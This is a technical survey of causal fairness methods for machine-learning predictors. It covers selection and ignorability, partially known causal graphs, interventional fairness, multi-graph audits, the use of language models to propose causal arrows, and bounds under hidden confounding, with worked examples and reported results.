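A graph that is mostly correct can also lead to the wrong conclusion about bias. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, asked a language model to draw graphs of 11 variables related to Alzheimer's disease, using only the variables' names and descriptions. In the reference graph, which has 19 arrows, sex affects a cognitive test score along only one path, through brain volume.

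Their method, which merges several complete graphs, matched the reference graph better on average than two simpler ways of questioning the same model. But it missed the arrow from sex to brain volume in all five runs. In four of them it gave sex no arrows, so the estimated effect of sex was zero, compared with −0.57 under the reference graph. Across the three methods, 12 of 15 runs led to a different verdict from the reference graph.

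Three of four conventional algorithms found no path from sex to the test score either. The fourth, GES, led to the right conclusion only because large errors along different paths cancelled out.

These results come from GPT-4o-mini, a language model from 2024, so they are not evidence about current models. Judging a graph by its overall accuracy can mislead with any model, however, because missing one arrow out of 19 barely changes the score but can remove the entire effect that an auditor wants to measure.

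### When people are missing from the data

Errors can arise even when all the arrows between the recorded variables are right. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, examine an assumption called *ignorability*. It means that the features people would have had in a given group are independent of the group they actually belong to:

X_{A←a} ⊥ A for every value a.

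A randomised trial justifies this assumption because it assigns treatment at random. In causal models of fairness, it usually follows from the assumptions that the background variables are independent and that A shares no causes with the other variables. Fawkes and colleagues found these assumptions in almost all the models they reviewed.

For the law-school data, ignorability implies that if the male applicants had been born female, they would still have gone to college, taken the LSAT and applied, with the same distribution of grades as the actual female applicants. This is implausible if some of those men would have been discouraged from a legal career. Most men at college in the 1950s would probably not have gone if they had been women.

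Ignorability is more plausible for sex in the whole population, because sex at birth is close to random. But it can fail among applicants if sex and grades influence who applies. Suppose that a barrier lowers every woman's score by one point, that people apply if they score at least 2, and that there are equal numbers of men and women at each level of ability, U:

| U | Score as a man | Applies as a man | Score as a woman | Applies as a woman |
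|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0 | No |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 1 | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | Yes | 3 | Yes |

The average score among applicants is 3 for men and 2.5 for women. A Level 3 model fitted to the applicants would therefore estimate women's disadvantage as half a point, when it is a full point. A woman with U = 4 scores 3, which is 0.5 above the women's average, while a man with U = 4 scores 4, which is 1 above the men's average. A predictor that uses these differences would still rank her below him, even though they have the same ability. Collecting more data on applicants would not correct the estimate.

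Fawkes and colleagues describe three situations in which ignorability could still hold. The data might cover the whole population, as a census does. The selection might be random, or at least not depend on sex and the features in a way that links them. Or the selection effects might happen to balance exactly, so that a person's chance of selection, relative to the average for their group, is the same in either group. They see no reason to expect such a balance in the law-school data.

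The Adult data fail a test of the balance condition. Women make up about half of the population but only a third of the records, and their overall chance of inclusion was about 0.475 times that of men. Under the condition, each woman's chance would be 0.475 times what it would have been if she were a man, so it could not exceed 47.5%. But the dataset includes every woman in the census data who met certain rules, such as working some hours and earning more than $100 a year, so these women's chance of inclusion was 100%.

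If ignorability holds for sex in the whole population, no model with independent background variables can give the true counterfactuals for sex in the Adult data, whatever the true graph is. But passing this test would not show that such a model is right, because the test detects only some violations.

A predictor that is counterfactually fair only under the wrong causal model still satisfies demographic parity among the people in the data, but Fawkes and colleagues argue that it has no causal guarantee. They add that identifying path-specific effects generally requires the same independence, so earlier path-specific experiments on the Adult dataset also lack that guarantee.

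An analyst might try to avoid the problem by asking what would happen if an applicant's sex changed at the moment of application. Fawkes and colleagues reply that the analyst should then change only the entry for sex, because the applicant had earned their grades before then.

They do not assume ignorability for race even in the whole population. A child's race is associated with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood at birth, so a comparison between racial groups does not resemble a randomised trial.

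Silva agrees that selection is extremely important, and adds that it often changes between training and deployment. But he says that early papers used simple graphs to introduce new ideas, not to suggest that ignorability always holds.

Silva's reading of the definition, under which the causes of a protected attribute need not be protected, helps with race. An analyst who has data on a family's circumstances at birth can include those circumstances in the graph without assuming that they are independent of race. This reading does not solve the selection problem for sex. In the example of the four ability levels, sex has no causes, yet the estimated disadvantage is only half its true size. To correct the estimate, the analyst would need data on the people who did not apply, or a justified assumption about them.

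## Working with a partly known graph

A predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. Identifying those variables doesn't always require the whole causal graph. Zuo and colleagues start from the class of graphs that fit the data, add what an expert knows about the directions of arrows, and work out which variables the protected attribute does not affect.

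### Turning expert knowledge into arrows

Suppose that a lender records each applicant's nationality, occupation, neighbourhood, debt and history of serious illness, and that nationality is the protected attribute. A discovery algorithm returns this CPDAG, in which a plain line means that the data fit either direction:

nationality — occupation, nationality — neighbourhood,

occupation → debt, neighbourhood → debt, illness → debt.

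Nationality may affect which jobs people can get, but a skilled job may also help someone become a citizen. There are four ways to direct the two plain lines. The data rule out the one in which both arrows point into nationality, because occupation and neighbourhood would then be independent in the whole population. Three graphs remain:

| Directions | What nationality affects |
|---|---|
| nationality → occupation and nationality → neighbourhood | Occupation, neighbourhood, debt |
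| occupation → nationality → neighbourhood | Neighbourhood, debt |
| neighbourhood → nationality → occupation | Occupation, debt |

Now an expert says that occupation affects nationality, because work visas lead to citizenship. The line between them therefore points from occupation to nationality. Neighbourhood cannot also point into nationality, so the other line must point from nationality to neighbourhood.

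This inference is one of four rules that Christopher Meek published in 1995. Another rule directs a line whenever the opposite direction would create a loop. The other two cover arrangements of four variables in which a wrong direction would lead to a loop or a forbidden pair of arrows elsewhere. An analyst applies the rules until they direct no more lines. The result is a *maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graph*, or MPDAG, which represents all the graphs that fit both the data and the expert's knowledge.

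Some facts settle the direction of more lines than others. If the expert had said that nationality affects occupation, the line to neighbourhood would have stayed undirected, because two of the three graphs are consistent with that statement and they differ in the direction of that line.

### Sorting the variables

Every other variable in an MPDAG belongs to one of three groups relative to A. A *definite descendant* descends from A in every graph the MPDAG represents, a *definite non-descendant* in none of them, and a *possible descendant* in some but not all. Before the expert gives any input, debt is a definite descendant of nationality, illness is a definite non-descendant, and occupation and neighbourhood are possible descendants.

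With five variables we can check this by listing the graphs. With thirty there may be far too many, so Zuo and colleagues prove a test that uses only the MPDAG. Take a variable T and look for paths from A to T that never run against an arrow and have no shortcuts, meaning that no two variables on the path are linked except neighbours. The *critical set* of T contains every variable that comes immediately after A on such a path. The test then has three outcomes:

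1. If the critical set is empty, T is a definite non-descendant.
2. If A has an arrow into any member of the set, or if any two members are not linked to each other, T is a definite descendant.
3. Otherwise, T is a possible descendant.

If two members of the critical set are unlinked, T must be a descendant of A, even when A has only plain lines to the set. T could be a non-descendant only if all those lines pointed into A. But two unlinked variables that both point into A would leave a trace in the data, and the discovery algorithm would already have drawn those arrows. At least one line must therefore point out of A, and the rest of that path to T must also point away from A.

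Applied to the lender's graph, the test gives:

| Variable | Critical set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | Occupation and neighbourhood, not linked | Definite descendant |
| Occupation | Occupation | Possible descendant |
| Neighbourhood | Neighbourhood | Possible descendant |
| Illness | Empty | Definite non-descendant |

So we know that nationality affects debt without knowing how. If people's jobs also determined where they could afford to live, an edge would link occupation and neighbourhood. Arrows from both could then point into nationality, and debt would be only a possible descendant of nationality.

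The algorithm finds each critical set by searching outwards from A. The search for each variable takes time at most proportional to the number of A's neighbours times the number of edges, so the algorithm can handle large graphs.

### A strict predictor and a relaxed one

Zuo and colleagues use this sorting to train two predictors. The strict one, which they call Fair, uses only definite non-descendants. It is counterfactually fair whichever graph in the class is true, but it may have few features to predict from, as in the lender's case, where it could use only illness.

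The relaxed predictor, FairRelax, also uses the possible descendants, since many of them may not be descendants in the true graph. But sorting the variables one at a time does not show whether a group of them must include a descendant. In each of the lender's three graphs, nationality affects occupation or neighbourhood or both, so a relaxed predictor that used both variables would always include at least one descendant, although neither is a definite descendant on its own. A developer who wants to use several possible descendants should check them together.

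### When nothing causes the protected attribute

If A has no causes in the graph, there is no uncertainty about which features descend from it. Every line that touches A becomes an arrow pointing out of it, and Meek's first rule extends the direction along each path. Zuo and colleagues prove that every other feature is then either definitely a descendant of A or definitely not one. The strict predictor therefore uses the same features it would use if the developer knew the whole graph, even though some other lines may still have no direction.

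For sex, the assumption often looks safe, since neither education nor salary can change a person's sex at birth. It is less safe for nationality, as in the work visa example, or for religion, which depends on where a person comes from. Zuo and colleagues, following Kusner and colleagues, suggest that place of origin should then be protected too, so that the earliest protected attribute is one with no recorded causes.

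Even for race and sex, the assumption that no arrow points into the protected attribute can produce absurd arrows. In the Florida court records, race is associated with age, so an algorithm that links the two has to draw the arrow from race to age. The same could happen with sex in the Adult data, where the women are younger than the men. The analyst can forbid such links, but then the graph leaves a real association unexplained.

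The method also assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that people's characteristics did not affect whether they were included in the data, because the discovery algorithm relies on both assumptions. A hidden cause such as family wealth could lead the algorithm to link nationality to income, and the developer could then lose a usable feature.

### How well it works

Zuo and colleagues tested the predictors on random graphs with 10 to 40 variables and twice as many arrows. They generated 100 graphs of each size and used linear equations to generate 1,000 records from each graph. One randomly chosen variable served as the protected attribute and another as the outcome. They measured unfairness as the average absolute difference between a person's prediction and their counterfactual prediction, which the simulation can compute exactly.

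In the main experiment, they derived the class of graphs from the true graph and revealed the directions of some of the plain lines. In another, they used the discovery algorithm GES to learn the class from the data. These are the averages for 10 variables and 20 arrows:

| Predictor | Unfairness, correct class | Unfairness, learned class | Error (RMSE), correct class | Error (RMSE), learned class |
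|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.288 | 0.264 | 0.621 | 0.616 |
| All except A | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.637 | 0.631 |
| Relaxed | 0.023 | 0.084 | 1.031 | 1.071 |
| Strict | 0 | 0.079 | 1.137 | 1.112 |
| Non-descendants in the true graph | 0 | 0 | 1.065 | 1.079 |

With the correct class, the strict predictor is perfectly fair, but its error is 83% higher than that of the predictor with all features. Most of this loss comes from the fairness requirement, since knowing the true graph would reduce the error only from 1.137 to 1.065. These figures are averages, and the results varied a lot between graphs. In about 10 of the 100 graphs, almost every variable descended from A, which left the fair predictors with almost no variables to use.

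With the learned class, the strict predictor loses its guarantee. It still removes about 60% of the unfairness that remains after dropping A, but it is hardly fairer than the relaxed predictor. Most of its remaining unfairness therefore seems to come from descendants that the learned graph wrongly labelled as safe. Learning the class more than tripled the relaxed predictor's unfairness, although Zuo and colleagues write that it makes little difference to that predictor. The conditions also favoured GES, since the equations were linear and there were no hidden confounders.

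The relaxed predictor becomes fairer as experts supply more of the graph's missing directions. In another set of simulations with 10 variables, its unfairness was 0.075 when the researchers revealed the directions of 10% of the undirected edges, 0.023 at 30%, 0.018 at 60% and zero at 100%. A predictor that dropped only A had an unfairness of 0.587 in the same simulations.

The real-data test used records of 395 secondary-school students, with sex as the protected attribute and average mathematics grade as the outcome. The researchers ran GES with the background knowledge that age affects which school a student attends and whether they receive extra support, and assumed that nothing causes sex. The resulting graph showed four variables as descendants of sex: weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out with friends, and study time. Dropping them raised the error from 3.49 to 3.51, while measured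 unfairness fell from 0.761 for the full model to zero.

That zero was inevitable because the researchers generated the counterfactual students from a graph in the same learned class. The small loss of accuracy is more informative because it suggests that these four variables added little to the other features, so a developer here could reasonably leave them out as a precaution.

### Using descendants under a weaker criterion

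The strict predictor uses only features that do not descend from the protected attribute A, so sometimes it cannot be built. In *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) found this problem in a dataset of 32,581 borrowers, where every other feature descended from age. Their alternative keeps all the features, including A, and penalises A's influence during training.

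It aims at *interventional fairness*, a criterion from earlier work by Salimi and colleagues. The analyst names some *admissible attributes*, which play much the same part as resolving variables. For a construction job, physical strength might be admissible even though sex affects it. A predictor is interventionally fair if, for all values a and a′ of A and every value x of the admissible attributes,

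P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(X_ad = x)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′), do(X_ad = x)).

The training works like this:

1. Group variables joined by plain lines into blocks, and estimate the distribution of each block given its causes. The directions inside a block do not matter.
2. Use these distributions to generate artificial records with A set to a, and others with A set to a′.
3. Train a neural network to minimise the prediction error plus λ times the distance between its predictions for the two sets of records.

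Zuo and colleagues prove that an analyst can compute the required distributions exactly when no plain line joins A or an admissible attribute to a variable that is neither. The lender's expert could meet this condition for nationality with a single fact about work visas, although nationality would then have a cause. They also prove that an analyst can sort variables into descendants and non-descendants of A with certainty whenever no plain line touches A. Assuming that A has no causes is therefore sufficient for a certain sorting, but not necessary.

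If plain lines do touch A, the method averages the unfairness over every permissible way of directing them and penalises that average. But the average can be low even when the predictor is badly unfair under the true graph. For example, if the unfairness is 0 under one graph and 0.2 under the other, the penalty is based on 0.1, though the true value may be 0.2. Penalising the largest unfairness across the graphs would be safer.

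In the red-car example, the strict predictor must discard a driver's colour preference, X, because it is a descendant of the protected attribute, A. This leaves the predictor with no features, while the penalised network can use X to learn the fair prediction, X − 2A.

Interventional fairness is a weaker guarantee than counterfactual fairness because, like a test of average effects, it lets gains for some people offset losses for others. But counterfactual fairness depends on the structural equations, which an MPDAG does not contain.

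In simulations with 5 to 30 variables, some values of λ gave unfairness about as low as the strict predictor's and error about as low as the full-feature model's. Tests on student and credit data showed a similar trade-off. But the causal graph mattered little in those two tests, because the researchers had no admissible attributes and assumed that nothing causes sex or age. Under those conditions, setting A to a value has the same effect as selecting people who have that value, so the criterion becomes demographic parity. Indeed, the researchers measured fairness on the test data by splitting the students by sex, which left only 19 girls and 20 boys. The graph matters when A has causes or when the analyst accepts some of A's effects.

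### Auditing with many graphs

An auditor who tests a finished model has a different use for an uncertain graph. She can run the audit under many plausible graphs and see how much the answer changes. Valério and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. State what the graph may not contain, such as an arrow from occupation to age.
2. Draw many samples from the training data with replacement, each the size of the original, and run a discovery algorithm on each one.
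3. List every graph in each resulting class.
4. Fit linear equations to each graph, generate counterfactual records and calculate the switch rates.
5. Report the average switch rate and the interval that contains the middle 95% of the results.

They also measure how much the graphs disagree. If a given arrow appears in a share p of the graphs, its *entropy* is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

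The entropy is 0 for an arrow that appears in all the graphs, about 0.47 for one that appears in 90%, and 1 for one that appears in half. The overall figure is the average over every arrow that appears at least once. In the lender's three graphs, the three arrows into debt each have an entropy of 0. The lines to occupation and neighbourhood produce four more arrows. Each of these appears in one or two of the three graphs and has an entropy of 0.92. The average over all seven arrows is 0.52.

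Valério and colleagues first tried the audit on artificial data, in which A affects the features X₁ and X₂ and nothing affects A. They drew 100 samples under each of five restrictions. The last column gives the positive switch rate for a logistic regression when A changes from 0 to 1.

| Restriction | Graphs | Entropy, all arrows | Entropy, A and its descendants | Positive switch rate (95% interval) |
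|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 20.5% (0–60%) |
| Nothing causes A | 109 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 57.9% (50–67%) |
| A stricter causal order | 100 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 57.6% (50–63%) |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 209 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.4% (0–7%) |
| No arrow from A to X₂ | 100 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 18.4% (0–59%) |

The counts include repeats, since three variables allow only 25 graphs. Ruling out causes of A reduced the average number of graphs per sample from 3.3 to 1.1.

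The 20.5% average in the first row is misleading. If the 109 graphs in the second row are the third of the original 327 in which nothing causes A, the other two-thirds must have an average switch rate of about 2%, and hardly any graph has a rate near 20.5%. An auditor should look at the whole spread of results, which here falls into two clusters, one near zero and one near 58%.

The fourth row uses the misleading restriction described earlier, which forbids an arrow that exists in the true graph. The auditor might have noticed the error because overall entropy rose compared with the second row. But the entropy for A and its descendants, which Valério and colleagues consider more important for a fairness audit, fell from 0.37 to 0.26.

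In the analysis of the Florida court records, race, age and sex came before all other variables, and links among the three were forbidden. These constraints reduced the number of graphs from 1,061 to 352 and the overall entropy from 0.59 to 0.26, though the entropy for race and its descendants rose from 0.26 to 0.33. The switch rates varied little between graphs. When white defendants' race was changed to Black, the 95% interval was 41.7% to 42.3% for a random forest and 24.5% to 29.1% for logistic regression. For a third classifier, both ends of the interval were 28.8%.

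These narrow intervals leave out the uncertainty from testing a limited number of people, so they do not show that the audit is accurate to a fraction of a point. Even if all 1,230 defendants in the test set had counted towards the 28.8%, sampling error alone would be about 2.5 points either way. The graphs agree partly because the equations are linear, so the arrows among the other features make little difference once race comes first. A non-linear model could give a different answer under all 352 graphs.

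On the Adult income data, the audit's result depended heavily on the restrictions placed on the graph. With no restrictions, the audit found little sign of discrimination by sex, with wide uncertainty. When Valério and colleagues placed sex, race, age and native country first in the causal order and forbade links among them, the audit found with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women. However, sex is associated with both age and race in this dataset, and the selection problem that Fawkes and colleagues found in it remains. The audit's uncertainty interval does not account for either problem.

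Overall entropy also rose on the Adult data, from 0.50 to 0.67. Valério and colleagues suggest that a rise means the data do not support the new restriction. That can't be right in general, because the restriction here was true (a person's occupation certainly does not cause their age). In the artificial data, a false restriction lowered the entropy for A and its descendants. Entropy measures how stable the algorithm's output is, not whether it is correct.

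### Asking a language model for the arrows

Experts are scarce, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about cause and effect. Several researchers have therefore used language models to supply the missing knowledge, usually from the names and descriptions of the variables.

A language model's answers about causes depend heavily on how researchers ask. Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring*, built graphs of the Adult data with two conventional algorithms and three methods based on GPT-4. The first GPT-4 method asks about every pair of variables. The second, breadth-first search, starts with the variables that have no causes and asks what each one affects. The third, the paper's own hybrid, chooses which pairs to ask about by combining the strength of the association in the data, GPT-4's confidence and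 the number of times it has already asked. The table shows the paths from age, sex and race to income, and the estimated total effect.

| Method | Direct paths | Indirect paths | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 1 | 32 | 0.386 |
| GES | 2 | 5 | 0.214 |
| GPT-4, every pair | 3 | 401 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4, breadth-first | 0 | 11 | 0.0001 |
| GPT-4, hybrid | 1 | 0 | 0.008 |

The table shows that one language model can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. The hybrid method found no effect of race. The table cannot show which method is best, because nobody knows the true graph for these data.

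Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, measured the accuracy of causal discovery methods on an artificial version of the Adult data. They generated the data from a known graph with 15 variables and 28 arrows, and added measurement errors, wrong labels and a hidden confounder. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found. A perfect graph has an F1 of 1.

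The hybrid method scored 0.585, against 0.473 for GES, 0.470 for asking about every pair and 0.456 for breadth-first search. It proposed only 17 arrows on average, and about 79% of them were right. It was the only method that found the direct arrows from sex and race to income without adding one from age. The other two language-model methods added the arrow from age, and the conventional algorithms missed both true arrows.

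There are good reasons to discount this success. The hybrid has several settings, and Zanna and Sano reported the configurations that performed best, which a user without the true graph could not identify. It also missed more than half of the true arrows. The "true" graph itself came from plausible links in earlier fairness research, which may well have been in GPT-4's training data. Agreement with that graph shows that the model's output matches the field's assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold for real people. For example, a direct effect of age on income counts as an error in this benchmark, although many employers pay for seniority.

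Zanna and Sano warn of the related danger that the model may repeat social stereotypes as causal claims. An auditor who asks whether race causes crime could get a causal arrow that reflects prejudice, and then use that arrow to decide what counts as bias.

The Alzheimer's study by Nagesh and colleagues shows how an arrow can go missing. In each run, GPT-4o-mini proposed three complete graphs, merged the best two and then edited the result. All the initial proposals included at least one arrow out of sex, and in four of the five runs the merged graph kept at least one. When editing, the model was instructed to remove weakly justified arrows, and in three of those four runs it removed every arrow out of sex. Even so, editing slightly improved the average F1 score, from 0.680 to 0.691. When asked about one pair of variables at a time, the same model made the opposite error, adding a false direct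 arrow from sex to the cognitive test score in four of five runs. One run gave a confident effect estimate in the wrong direction.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may do much better, but the two errors will still have different consequences. For a developer building a strict predictor, a false arrow out of A means discarding a useful feature, while a missing one lets A influence the predictions. She should therefore keep any arrow out of A that the model proposes unless there is a specific reason to delete it, a rule that Nagesh and colleagues also suggest adding to their method. An auditor has no safer error to prefer, because either one can reverse her verdict.

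A developer also needs much less from a language model than a whole graph. The data already determine some arrows, and only the plain lines on paths out of A affect which features are safe. An expert could check the model's suggestions for those few lines one by one. None of these three studies tested a language model on this narrower task.

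## Bounds and sensitivity analysis when causes are hidden

An audit that covers many graphs, like the one by Valério and colleagues, allows for uncertainty about the arrows between recorded variables. But even if all those arrows are right, an unrecorded cause such as family wealth may affect several of the variables, or the model's equations may be unknown.

When some causes are hidden, an analyst can still assume a certain amount of hidden confounding and find the worst result it could produce. Other options are to compute the range of answers that fit the data, or to train one predictor that is nearly fair under several rival causal models.

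### Assuming an amount of confounding

Sensitivity analysis dates back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. The analyst assumes a hidden cause has a certain strength, recalculates the effect, and repeats this with stronger causes until the conclusion changes. An expert then judges whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, apply this idea to predictors trained on error terms, such as Fair Add. They represent hidden confounding as a correlation between the error terms of two features. In their law-school model, race affects GPA, and race and GPA both affect the LSAT score. The procedure has five steps:

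1. Fit the equations as if the errors were independent, and train a predictor on the errors.
2. Choose a correlation p and refit the equations with that correlation between the errors.
3. Use the refitted equations to generate each student's counterfactual grades.
4. Use the original equations to calculate the errors for those counterfactual grades, and feed them to the predictor.
5. Average the squared difference between the new predictions and the original ones.

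If the errors are independent, the two predictions match and the unfairness is zero. The analyst repeats the last four steps for a range of correlations.

With three or more features, she cannot just set every correlation to the maximum she allows. For example, if one error has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, those two cannot be uncorrelated. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore use a gradient search, which repeatedly adjusts all the correlations in the direction that most increases unfairness while keeping each one below the limit. This search can stop at a local maximum, so the true worst-case unfairness may be higher than the value it finds.

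On the law-school data, unfairness jumped as the correlation moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then climbed again. Negative correlations produced less unfairness than positive ones. The curve had a similar shape for a 2014 survey of British health-service staff, where the task was to predict health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation. At every correlation, the fair predictor was less unfair than two ordinary predictors, one of which used race.

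The comparison with ordinary predictors is not like for like because Kilbertus and colleagues scored those predictors by how far their outputs were from the fair predictor's, not by how much the outputs would change with race. A predictor that added one point to every fair prediction would score badly, even though race would have no effect on its outputs.

The rise in the fair predictor's unfairness is also doubtful, because a correlation between these errors should not change the counterfactuals at all. Suppose that both errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and that the true equations are

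G = −A + ε_G,  L = G + ε_L.

An analyst who assumes independent errors would fit L = 1.5G + 0.5A instead. Moving a student from group 1 to group 0 raises G by 1. The move raises L by 1 under the true equation and by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 under the fitted one. Both equations give the same counterfactual grades, so a predictor trained on the fitted errors is still fair.

The same holds for the polynomial equations that Kilbertus and colleagues used, because the terms for G and A can absorb any correlation. The measured rise therefore probably comes from the penalty on large weights they added when fitting the equations, or from numerical error. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect a small misspecification near 0 and numerical instability near 1.

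This kind of correlation does matter for path-specific effects. In the example, the part of race's effect on L that bypasses G is zero under the true equations but 0.5 under the fitted ones.

### Hidden causes of the protected attribute

A hidden common cause of the protected attribute and a feature is more serious, as when family wealth affects both nationality and income. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows for such causes and limits their strength with a number, Γ, which equals 1 when there is no hidden confounding. In the simplest version, Γ = 2 means that learning the hidden fact about a person could at most double or halve the odds that they belong to a given group. If half the population are locals but 80% of people from wealthy families are, knowing that someone's family is wealthy raises the odds of being local from 1 to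 4, so Γ must be at least 4.

For a given Γ, Schröder and colleagues calculate the largest and smallest possible direct, indirect and spurious effects. A trained model's output is a known function of its inputs, so they need to bound only the distribution of the mediators. They then train a neural network to predict accurately while keeping the worst of these possible effects under a chosen limit.

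The table gives the average bounds over five runs on artificial data with a hidden confounder:

| Training | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Constraint that assumes no hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Constraint on the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

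Adding any fairness constraint produces most of the improvement in the indirect effect. The worst-case constraint also removes most of the remaining direct effect, but that effect varied by about 0.05 between runs, as much as the effect itself.

In other tests on artificial data, the bounds contained the true effects whenever Γ was large enough. An auditor cannot determine from real data how large Γ needs to be, so choosing it depends on knowledge of the subject. Auditors can avoid choosing a single value by publishing results for several. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) proposes this for audits of forbidden causal routes, with results reported for a hidden confounder at four strengths, including zero.

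Criteria that use no causal model are also sensitive to flaws in the data. Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, tested common parity measures on 14 datasets and found that even minor biases in the data could undermine the results.

### Turning unknown equations into types of person

An analyst who does not want to limit the hidden causes can compute every answer that fits the data. In *PC-Fairness*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) do this with *response functions*, a technique Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced in 1994.

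Suppose that a tax classifier ignores nationality and flags everyone with a low income. Income is either high or low, and nationality may affect it through an unknown equation with any number of background variables. However complicated that equation is, each person must belong to one of four types:

| Type | Income as a local | Income as an immigrant |
|---|---|---|
| Always high | High | High |
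| High only as a local | High | Low |
| High only as an immigrant | Low | High |
| Always low | Low | Low |

The unknown equation therefore reduces to the share of each type among locals and among immigrants, and the data restrict these shares. Suppose that 100 people consist of 34 high-income locals, 16 low-income locals, 16 high-income immigrants and 34 low-income immigrants. Each high-income local must be "always high" or "high only as a local", and each person in the other three groups must also be one of two types.

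The average effect of being a local on the chance of a high income is the share of people who are "high only as a local" minus the share who are "high only as an immigrant". It is at most 68 percentage points, which happens if all 34 high-income locals and all 34 low-income immigrants are "high only as a local" and nobody is "high only as an immigrant". It is at least −32 points, which happens if the other 32 people are all "high only as an immigrant" and nobody is "high only as a local".

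If there are no hidden common causes, each type must be equally common among locals and immigrants. The average effect is then 68% − 32% = 36 points. The switch rate can still vary. It is 36% if 32 people are "always high", 32 are "always low" and 36 are "high only as a local". It is 100% if 68 people are "high only as a local" and 32 are "high only as an immigrant". Limiting Γ to 2 gives results between these extremes:

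| Hidden common causes of nationality and income | Average effect of being a local | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (Γ = 1) | 36 points | 36% to 100% |
| Γ of at most 2 | 4 to 52 points | 4% to 100% |
| Any strength | −32 to 68 points | 0% to 100% |

A hidden cause could explain the whole income gap if Γ were at least 2.125. At that threshold, half the population would always have high incomes and the other half always low ones, with locals making up 68% of the first half and 32% of the second. The odds of being a local would be 68 to 32, or 2.125, in the first half, compared with odds of 1 in the whole population.

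### When an interval supports a verdict

Wu and colleagues generalise this calculation to larger graphs and to effects along chosen routes. The unknowns are the share of each combination of types. Both the observed data and the effect are linear in these shares, so linear programming can find the largest and smallest effects that fit the data. These bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions.

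The auditor then compares the interval with a tolerance, τ. If the whole interval lies between −τ and τ, the predictor passes. If the whole interval lies above τ or below −τ, it fails. Otherwise the data do not support a verdict.

A wide interval can therefore be conclusive. If an auditor tolerates a switch rate of up to 10%, the classifier in the table fails when there are no hidden common causes, because its rate is somewhere between 36% and 100%. With Γ = 2, the lower end of the interval is 4%, so she cannot tell whether the rate exceeds 10%.

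If hidden causes can be arbitrarily strong, the interval for the average effect is exactly 100 points wide and always includes zero, so the analysis can never show that nationality affects income, however large the observed gap. The Berkeley test by Bhadane and colleagues has a similar weakness.

Wu and colleagues found the same problem on artificial data with a hidden confounder. Their intervals for the effect in four groups of people were each 100 percentage points wide. In one group, the interval ran from −45 to 55 points, while the true effect was 15. The outcome rate in that group was 45%, and subtracting it from 0% and from 100% gives the same interval. The data therefore provided no information about the counterfactual rate.

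The intervals were much narrower in artificial data without hidden confounders. With a tolerance of 10 points, the predictor failed Wu and colleagues' test for one group, with an interval of 13 to 28 points, and passed for another, with an interval of −8 to −2 points. The test was inconclusive for two other groups.

People in the Adult income data were divided into eight groups by age, education and marital status. The intervals showed unfairness in four groups and fairness in one, and were inconclusive in three. An earlier method that assumes no hidden confounders was inconclusive in four. These results depend on the assumed graph and do not address the selection problem in the Adult data.

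The number of types grows quickly with the number of causes. A binary feature has four types with one binary cause, 16 with two, and 256 with three. Wu and colleagues note that only some variables need this treatment, such as those that a hidden confounder directly affects.

### Sampling the possible models

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, sample from the models that fit the data instead of searching for the extremes. Their algorithm works as follows:

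1. Run the discovery algorithm FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, and use knowledge of the subject to rule out some of the resulting graphs.
2. Represent each hidden cause as a variable with a limited number of values. Rho and colleagues prove that a finite number is enough. For example, 17 values are enough for a graph with four binary variables that are all linked through hidden causes.
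3. Assign each person a random hidden value that fits their record, update the equations and the probabilities of the hidden values to match, and calculate the effect. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the interval that contains the middle 95% of the calculated effects.

In a simulation with 50,000 records, these intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects. Rho and colleagues then applied the method to COMPAS, the reoffending tool used in Florida, and examined the chance of a risk score above 5 on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows each effect's contribution to the gap between groups, in percentage points. (The sign of the direct effect is reversed here so that the contributions add up.)

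| Comparison | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants against all others | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Over 30 against under 30 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Men against women | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

The interval for race is only 4.2 points wide, but it doesn't help explain how the gap arose. Rho and colleagues' graph has no directed path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by assumption. The spurious effect must therefore equal the whole observed gap, and the interval is just another estimate of that gap.

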